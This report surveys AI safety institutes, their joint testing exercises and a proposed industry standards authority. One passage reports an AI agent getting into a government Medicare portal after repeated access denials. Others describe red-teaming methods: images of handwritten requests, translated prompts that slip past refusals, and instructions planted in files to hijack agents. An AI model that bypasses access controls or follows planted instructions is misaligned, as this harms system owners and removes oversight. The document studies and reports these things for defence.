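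The cabinet approved the revision on 14 July. Ministers also want to avoid depending too much on any one country or company, according to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. For now, that aim conflicts with the first, because the models that alarmed them are American. Japan has a start. Anthropic already has an arrangement with the institute, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026).

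India's institute is at a much earlier stage. The government announced it in January 2025 as a hub with partner universities, within the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme for developing AI. In October 2026 the government still had not formally established the institute. According to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026), Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 projects on safe and trusted AI were already in place and that more would follow once the institute existed.

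In a hub of this kind, a small central office chooses the questions and university teams work on them. This costs little and lets a large country use researchers it already has. It suits work on published models, such as checking whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice in Hindi. It is much less suited to secret work, because a developer may agree to show an unreleased model to ten officials in a secure building but is unlikely to show it to a dozen campuses.

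Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained at the same event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and whoever writes it decides what counts as a failure. An American test of bias might include many questions about race and none about caste. If India only borrows tests, it can check models only for the problems that concern other countries. The 13 projects may eventually produce an Indian benchmark, but none had done so by October.

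### Singapore, South Korea and Canada: research and testing

In May 2024 Singapore designated the existing Digital Trust Centre, which Nanyang Technological University had hosted since June 2022, as its AI safety institute. Wikipedia puts the institute's funding at S$10 million a year. Araujo and colleagues list $37 million of set-up funding from 2022, which was worth about S$50 million, or five years of funding at that rate. The two figures probably describe the same money. If so, most of the institute's budget dates from before it had a mandate for AI safety.

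The institute develops ways to test models for data leaks, cyber threats, fraud and harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. It also checks whether safeguards work in languages other than English, which matters in a country with four official languages. Developers largely use English examples to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that refuses a request in English may still answer it in Tamil.

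To test whether a model's safeguards work equally well across languages, testers can write 100 requests that the model should refuse, have native speakers translate them, and give every version to the same model. If the model refuses 95 of the English requests and 70 of the Tamil ones, its safeguards are weaker in Tamil. The testers also have to check the translations and answers by hand, because a model that misunderstands a request may give a harmless reply that looks like a refusal.

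Singapore can do this work well without early access to models, because the weakness will still be there after release. Testers in London or Washington also have less reason to do it. In October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations' special envoy for digital technologies, cited the Singaporean institute as an example of the minimum every country should build. The Singaporean institute is a more realistic model for most countries than the British one, which costs many times as much.

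South Korea announced its institute in May 2024 and opened it that November. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, hosts it, so the Korean institute started out among engineers, unlike the Japanese one, which started out among administrators. The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports a total of 30 participants from the two countries.

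At the workshop, the Korean institute presented its policy research, its model evaluations and its work on multimodal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with pictures or sound as well as text. Text-only testing would miss the flaw in a model that refuses a typed request for help with a bomb but answers when the same words appear in a photograph of a handwritten note. The workshop shows that the institute has methods worth sharing, though published scores would be more useful to outsiders than a presentation to colleagues.

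Canada promised C$50 million over five years for its institute in April 2024 and launched it that November, within the federal department responsible for innovation and industry. The institute aims to advance the science of AI safety and help the government understand the risks of advanced systems. It works largely through two existing organisations. CIFAR, a research charity, runs a grant programme for independent researchers, and the National Research Council, the government's laboratory, carries out projects on official priorities.

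This arrangement suits a country whose universities trained many of the field's leading researchers. A grant can support work that no developer has asked for, and the researchers don't need a company's permission to begin. But a minister who wants to know whether a model due next month can break into a bank's computer systems won't find out from a three-year project on alignment theory. She would have to ask the British or the Americans, or wait for the developer's own report.

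### The EU AI Office: evaluation with a law behind it

The European Commission launched the AI Office within its own organisation in early 2024. Araujo and colleagues put its set-up funding at €46.5 million. The office's main purpose is to apply the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It also has an AI safety unit and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes.

The Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. The strictest apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

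The clearest example of what the AI Office produces is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the Office's support and delivered to the Commission in July 2025. Companies can sign and follow the code to show that they are meeting their duties, while those that refuse to sign have the same duties but must show compliance another way.

The Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can start by asking a provider for documents. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access needed. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider, including for refusing access, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

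No other body described so far can do this. When Anthropic left the British institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, the institute could only negotiate. But the Office's powers depend on a company offering its model in Europe, so they are of little use against a model that its developer restricts to approved partners in the United States. The Act also does not require the Office to approve a model before release, so a company can launch a model that the Office has never examined.

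The power to punish also changes the purpose of the tests. British testers examine what a model can do, while European officials ultimately have to determine whether the provider has broken the law, with evidence that would stand up in court. The Office's access is more secure than the British institute's, but companies have more reason to give it only what it asks for.

### Australia: from adviser to part of a regulatory system

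On 25 November 2025, Australia announced an AI safety institute to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action against risks (Ayres and Charlton, 2025, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It was expected to start in early 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*, but on 25 May 2026 the Australian Government (2026) still described it as "currently being established".

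At first the government wanted the institute to help existing regulators. *Keep Australians safe*, part of the Australian Government's national AI plan, said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI. The institute would tell regulators what new models could do, and each regulator would decide how to respond. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that the institute also replaced an advisory body that the government had announced in 2024 and that was expected to develop mandatory rules. So in late 2025, Australia appeared to be moving away from binding rules for AI developers.

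The institute started with a small budget, which Dudley-Nicholson reports as A$29.9 million over four years, with only A$3.5 million in the first financial year. The average of about A$7.5 million a year is a sixteenth of the A$120 million she reports for the British institute. That average would pay fewer than 30 researchers at the top salary the British institute has advertised, with nothing left for computers.

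Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, nevertheless told a conference in July 2026 that the Australian AI Safety Institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operation. His speech, *AI Safety Forum*, did not name the models or give any results, but he said that the team, led by Kate Conroy, included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. The institute's *About us* page lists the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency, among its technical partners. These partnerships make the testing more plausible than the budget alone would suggest.

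Charlton described two research projects. In the first, the Australian institute and the non-profit Gradient Institute are studying what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. For example, a supplier's agent might read a message with a hidden instruction and pass it on in an ordinary invoice. Twenty customers' agents might then read the invoice, and some might pass the instruction on again. Each company would see only its own part of the chain, so none could tell where the trouble began. In the second project, CSIRO is studying how people can supervise and check very capable AI systems, with support from the Australian institute and British partners.

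#### The breach and the announcement of November 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way in after being denied access several times, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. Investigators have so far found no sign that it took personal information. OpenAI informed the government only in September, in an email to a public mailbox.

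The government responded on 10 November by promising to legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
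- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt when standards and rules change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties and could impose "significant penalties". The institute would supply technical expertise, and officials said it would also carry out the independent assessments of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

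This was a change of direction. In July, Charlton had still defended leaving AI to the existing regulators, arguing that they understood their sectors and could act faster. But none of them had learned of the breach in time, and the company had no clear duty to tell them.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia a "first mover", according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. However, the EU AI Office had been able to enforce similar duties since August. Australia has not yet published a bill, and cash.ch expects one to reach parliament in early 2027. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not said which companies the duties would cover, what counts as an incident or how quickly a company would have to report one.

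The Australian plan separates the tester from the regulator, which could make companies less guarded than they may be with the EU AI Office. But this only works if the institute doesn't pass everything to the regulator. A parliamentary committee on AI recommended limits on how authorities could use what companies disclose, and the government has agreed to explore such protections for reports of incidents. Without them, a company could reasonably be as guarded with the institute as with the regulator. That would also affect voluntary cooperation, such as the agreement Ayres announced with Anthropic, which includes work with the institute on understanding new capabilities.

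Staffing may be the harder problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people able to do the testing. An institute that chooses its own projects can limit its work to what its staff can handle, but if the law requires independent evaluations, the institute has to complete them on time for every company the law covers. The committee's final report, published by early December, recommended more funding for the institute.

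### China's association

China had a body with a similar name, the Chinese AI Safety Network, before it had one that claimed to be its counterpart to the foreign institutes. Araujo and colleagues looked at the network in 2024 and found little government involvement. They could not tell whether the projects on its English-language website were the network's work, or whether its members would have done them anyway.

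The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, at the time of the international AI summit in Paris. Its members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The association presents itself as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes and says its purpose is research and cooperation with other countries.

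The association is best understood as a group of experts with government backing, whose views need not be the government's own. Unlike the British institute, it is not a government agency, but several of its members depend on the state, and it could hardly represent China abroad without official approval. A foreign official who reaches an understanding with the association has therefore not reached one with the ministries that regulate Chinese AI companies.

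The association published little under its own name, at least in its first months, but its members do publish technical work. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a framework for managing the risks of frontier models and tests based on it. This shows that Chinese institutions can do the kind of research the British institute does. It is weaker evidence of what the association contributes, because the laboratory had its own staff and computers and might have done the same work without the association. The doubt that Araujo and colleagues raised about the earlier network applies here too.

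### Does the name describe one kind of institution?

The definition based on the first three institutes (safety-focused, governmental and technical) fits some of these bodies better than others. Singapore's institute is technical but is based in a university. Japan's is governmental but leaves much of the technical research to a partner. The EU AI Office has all three features, and also has powers that the first institutes deliberately went without. China's association has technical members but no clear place in government.

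The bodies share a diplomatic role. When British officials want to discuss model testing with Japan, Canada or the EU, they know whom to contact. Araujo and colleagues included several bodies with other names in their survey partly because those bodies played this role. The role is useful and a country can fill it with a small staff, but filling it doesn't show whether that staff has ever tested a frontier model.

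The differences may shrink. Mythos led Japan to plan its own tests, and the Medicare breach led Australia to plan a law, so both countries are moving towards work that their institutes did not originally do. The remaining differences still matter when one institute wants to rely on another's work. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the Australian committee wants evaluators inside AI laboratories with "employee-like access". It suggests that companies training models overseas could meet this requirement through the network of institutes. The British institute could perhaps provide such evaluators. A university centre in Singapore or a secretariat in Tokyo would need different staff, and probably a different agreement with the developer, before Australia could accept its work as a substitute.

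## The international network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its main aim is to make it possible for institutes to rely on each other's tests. For example, to rely on a British test of an American model, the Australian institute has to trust that its own staff would have reached much the same result. Members run tests together, compare the results and publish advice on testing, but the Network has no authority over developers.

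### From Seoul to San Francisco

The plan for a network came out of the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. Ten countries and the European Union agreed there, on 21 May 2024, to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They wanted their institutes to use compatible methods and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They also listed possible steps, such as sharing information about models' risks, monitoring AI incidents and writing evaluations together. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted that some of them already had two-way agreements. But ten members would need 45 such agreements to cover every pair.

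The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and membership was unchanged in July 2026. Kenya, the only African member, joined without having signed the Seoul Statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join separately. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members.

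In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas of work:

- **Research:** study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with the scientific community, and share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** develop common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing the results of national ones.
- **Guidance:** find shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
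- **Inclusion:** give countries at all levels of development information and tools, so that more of them can take part.

The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so an institute can withhold an alarming result without breaking a commitment. They left out incident monitoring, which the governments had suggested in Seoul.

### One model, three testers

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. At least two of these were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes were more interested in comparing their testing methods.

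One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. All three institutes first showed the model eight solved problems and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight, yet the American institute measured an accuracy of 96.4% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%.

The three teams exchanged their code and logs and read the model's answers together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how long it let that text be. For example, if the model correctly answers "$18.00" but the software accepts only "18", the answer is marked wrong. If a length limit cuts the text off before the model gives its final answer, there is no answer to mark.

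Once the teams had corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, though the model had not changed. Most of the apparent mistakes had therefore come from the test. If Singapore had tested one company's model and the Americans another's, they could have reported a clear gap between two equally good models, and nobody could have discovered the error from the scores alone.

The institutes also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model makes up answers. The Americans' score was 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. This time the gap came from differences in method rather than a mistake. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and had let the model reason before answering, while the other two had used basic instructions. The American score is probably closer to the best the model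 can do, and the British one to what a casual user would get. Either can be the right thing to measure, but readers need to know which was measured.

The Americans ran the third test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, on how well safeguards hold in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Native speakers could notice failures that a count of refusals would miss. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues,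 2026) reports that in Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

### The exercise on AI agents

The third exercise was the largest, and every member except the United States took part. The Network published the results in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

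Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Model A was large and closed, while Model B was smaller and open-weight. The report does not name any of the models. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, with local details such as the mobile payment service M-Pesa.

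In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the task was harmless, but the testers tried to hijack the agent with an instruction planted in a file. A third set of tasks tested for carelessness, such as whether an agent asked to post several messages from a file would notice that one contained a password.

Singapore ran the agents on its own software. France and South Korea also ran variations with other models or settings. The institutes translated the tasks into their own languages and marked the results in those languages, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English results.

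Model A passed an average of 46% of the tasks, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversations, the best scores were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large enough to suggest that safeguards built for conversation work less well when a model can act.

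An agent could fail by not completing a harmless task, which happened in about 30% of such tasks in English, so these scores do not mean that Model A behaved dangerously in 54% of cases. In Farsi, the scores could instead understate the danger. The Canadian team found that agents often began a harmful task but didn't finish it because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

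The comparison between languages is also uncertain. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone could move a score of 46% by about eight points in either direction. Translation added more noise. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, the mismatch caused the agent to fail.

The testers also had two other models, C and D, mark the agents' behaviour, and compared the results with human marking. Automated marking is far cheaper, so a good automated judge would be valuable to a small institute. But Model C disagreed with the human markers in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Both models were mostly too lenient. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and both classified the request as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

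#### Changing one setting at a time

Britain led the other half, which covered cyber-attacks. Testers from Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two more open-weight models, E and F, on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking puzzles, and Cybench, a much harder set of 40. They normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. With the ordinary instructions, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode but only about 11% on Cybench. The testers then changed one thing at a time to see what affected the scores.

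| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which sets how random a model's choices are | Between 0.55 and 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%. Model F's hardly changed. |
| Number of attempts | The scores became more certain over the first five attempts. Five more added little. |
| Token limit, doubled from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes. |
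| Extra instructions on how to reason | No benefit, and slightly lower scores on Intercode. |
| Removal of one of the agent's tools | Slightly lower scores. The agents usually found another way. |

Temperature probably affected the two models differently because of other settings. The testers had configured Model F to choose only among the most likely next words, which kept its output from varying much at any temperature, while Model E had no such limit. Two laboratories could therefore report the same temperature of 1.0 and still run different tests.

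The number of attempts matters because the models were inconsistent. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If a laboratory ran each task only once, its list of what the model can do would depend partly on chance, and a second laboratory would get a different list.

Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. More capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults, so the scores may underestimate what the models could do in a working environment.

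Even the finished report contains an error of this kind. In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues found that higher temperature hurt Model E but not Model F. Their summary swaps the two models, so a tester who read only the summary would be careful with the wrong one. UK AISI repeated the error in its shorter account.

### The new name

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI conference NeurIPS, and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

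In 2024 the members described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest ways to minimise harm. In the 2025 announcement, the purpose is to build shared ways of "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI". The word "safety" appears there only in the Network's old name, and "risk" does not appear. The main reason given for measuring AI is public trust, which the British government called vital to adoption. Including countries at all levels of development is no longer a stated aim.

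The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier text was a joint mission statement and the later one was a British press release. The 2024 statement also mentioned innovation and the benefits of AI. Still, a group that measures capabilities has a narrower task than one that also suggests how to reduce harm, and governments that disagree about regulation can belong to it more easily.

The American government described the Network's purpose in yet another way. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI's participation is meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits CAISI with founding the Network, although the plan came from eleven signatories in Seoul.

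### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement on evaluations, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. NIST presented them as practices for automated evaluations. Testers should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
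- choose settings that fit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short;
- report each evaluation separately, including what they did to draw out the model's abilities;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
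- consider different languages and cultures.

The eight points are uncontroversial, but the exercises show why they were worth writing down. Someone who read the transcripts of the encryption task, for example, would soon have noticed the wrong file name. The points don't include numbers, such as how many attempts are enough. Two institutes could follow all eight and still get scores nine points apart on the reading test, but a reader could then see why, which is an improvement.

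Members also listed five questions they had not settled. One was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The others were what testers should do first when money and time are short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, such as a bank's assistant with its filters and access to accounts, rather than the model inside it.

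The first question is odd for a network created to study risks. It makes sense if some members mainly want to compare products, because a test of general ability doesn't need a theory of harm. But a score on a test of the biological or cyber skills that worry governments most is hard to use without such a theory.

The Network met again in July 2026 in Seoul, beside the machine-learning conference ICML. By then three members had published answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute, INESIA, advises testers to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. It then recommends starting with quick tests and going deeper only if testers find something. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the innovation ministry, ISED, the Canadian institute argues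 for as much openness as possible. It would still withhold jailbreak details and sensitive test questions on weapons or hacking, partly because models might learn the answers from published tests.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people use applications rather than bare models. It recommends realistic test environments and grading by a mix of fixed rules, AI judges and humans. The July announcement included no paper on risk models or report templates.

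The main product of the Seoul meeting was the first best practice document from the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES (NAAIMES, 2026). It is written for third-party evaluators, such as private testing firms, and covers, in order, defining the objective, choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, drawing out the model's abilities, and running the tests with proper logs. It builds on NIST's guidelines for automated evaluations, so the Americans have strongly influenced the content even though they skipped the largest exercise. The members plan to cover agents next.

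### The case for the Network and the objections

Sharing the work saves money. For the agent exercise, the members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools and had native speakers mark the results. Few institutes could do this in nine languages on their own, least of all one with a budget as small as Australia's. The wider coverage also helped explain why agents seemed safer in some Farsi tasks, which an English-only test would have missed.

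The strongest argument for the Network is that it can make results comparable, and the maths test supports this well. Three competent teams got different answers and could find the cause only by sharing their code with one another. But producing comparable results requires regular practice on current models, and in November 2026 Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise later than July 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then. A token limit that was generous for Models E and F might stop a newer model halfway through an attack it could have completed.

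The Network's most obvious weakness is that it has no power over developers. It cannot make them hand over a model or delay a release, and because it withheld the names of the models in the agent exercise, the results could not embarrass any developer either. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with standards for containing dangerous models and a registry of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They argued that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough.

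One reply is that governments are responsible for binding rules, and the EU already has some. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Rules also need tests that different countries accept, and the Network can help provide those. This is a fair defence of the Network's usefulness, but it doesn't address the scientists' concern about models whose developers are outside the EU's reach.

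Adan and colleagues raise a different objection, that the members are not equal partners. They examined the published role of every institute in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote tasks, translated and marked, but is not documented as running a model in any exercise. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Direct access would be fairly easy to provide for open-weight models.

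The Network would find it harder to study unreleased models, because most of the important ones are American. Earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Business Standard reported, which would rule out most of the staff of nine of the ten members. Britain regained early access in October, after the White House's request to withhold models from it, but the other members did not benefit. NDTV Profit called this "preferential access" for the British institute. The agent exercise shows that the Network can study methods without American participation, although the testers still used CAISI's version of Cybench. It could not examine the next American model without that participation. The Network also seems unlikely to gain more formal powers while Donald Trump is president, since in September he dismissed worldwide AI regulation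 as a "globalist scheme".

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member of the network, and the founding documents don't explain why. Members can still download Chinese open-weight models and test them without asking, but they cannot expect Chinese institutes to use the same methods or to share what they learn about unreleased models. A smaller group of friendly governments can probably share sensitive findings more freely, which is a reasonable argument for leaving China out of some of the work.

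In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes' work to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers established by a resolution of all 193 member states. This would give China and India at least an indirect say in what the institutes measure without changing the network's membership. The American government might object to this, since it says it takes part in the network to counter authoritarian influence.

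## The plan for an industry standards authority

Of the bodies described so far, only the EU AI Office can punish a developer that refuses a test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed creating another body that might discipline its members, with the reported working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members, with or without a government regulator above it.

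In early December 2026 the authority was still a plan. None of the three companies had announced a launch, although some news aggregators describe it as launched.

### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, asked the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, with industry paying most of the cost. It would work like this:

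1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed. All other models are exempt.
2. The developer gives the body access up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in cyber security, biology and other high-risk fields, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
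4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling the model in the United States.
5. If serious flaws appear after release, the developer works with the body to fix them.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers never see and so cannot train their models on.

Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. In the interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that independent members should form a majority of the board, but his essay mentions only a board that "includes" independent experts.

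Hassabis had prepared the plan for months, but recent events made it more urgent. In June, the American government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hassabis said that testing models "in an ad hoc fashion" could not last, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had instead suggested a government agency, like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models.

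thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, that Hassabis had no plan for what to do if a model proved dangerous. The complaint is a little harsh, because the compulsory version would keep a model that failed off the American market. But Hassabis did not explain who would order a slowdown, or what would happen if a developer kept using a dangerous model internally. A check before release can also come too late, since agents acted against real systems during the British institute's cyber evaluations.

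### What OpenAI confirmed and what unnamed sources said

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A spokesperson said the discussions had been going on since July, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reported. Earlier that month, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written that the company would pursue voluntary standards "with or without government support". He added that they would complement, not replace, compulsory federal rules.

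Anthropic and Google did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The public confirmation of the joint work therefore comes only from OpenAI, although the head of one of the other two companies had proposed the idea.

The details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* first reported the talks on 13 September. OpenAI confirmed them two days later, which is a reason to take the outlet's later reporting seriously. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

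Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays the planned tasks. The authority would:

- set standards for testing, and support the outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice;
- decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs.

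The working group had not agreed on whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members wanted it to because they thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

The group had reportedly considered advisers to both President Trump and President Biden for chief executive, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano is clearly an expert, but his board seat shows how hard it will be to find people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that make them.

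The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but according to Asianet Newsable, the White House told them to reach agreement within the industry before it would get involved. Another reported reason is that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies could not rely on the government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

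The government has since pursued its own voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the companies keep to these dates, they will probably choose their auditors before the authority has decided who qualifies as an auditor.

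In July, Hassabis hoped the new body would be running before the end of the year. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and said he would spend more time on policy. On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace supporting a separate set of AI principles presented by King Charles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Those principles are also voluntary, and their backers did not design them to shape future regulation.

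### What the authority would add to the Forum

All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which leaves each member to choose and interpret its own tests. An authority could require every member to use the same tests, so that a claim about a model's risk would mean the same thing whichever company made it. For example, it could rule that a company may call a model "below the biological threshold" only after running a particular test, with at least ten attempts per task and the safeguards switched off.

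The authority could also set rules for auditors, since a company can now hire almost anyone and call the result an external audit. Nobody has published the actual requirements, but the authority might require auditors to have specialists in biology and cyber security, hold no shares in the developer and have access to the unreleased model for a minimum number of days.

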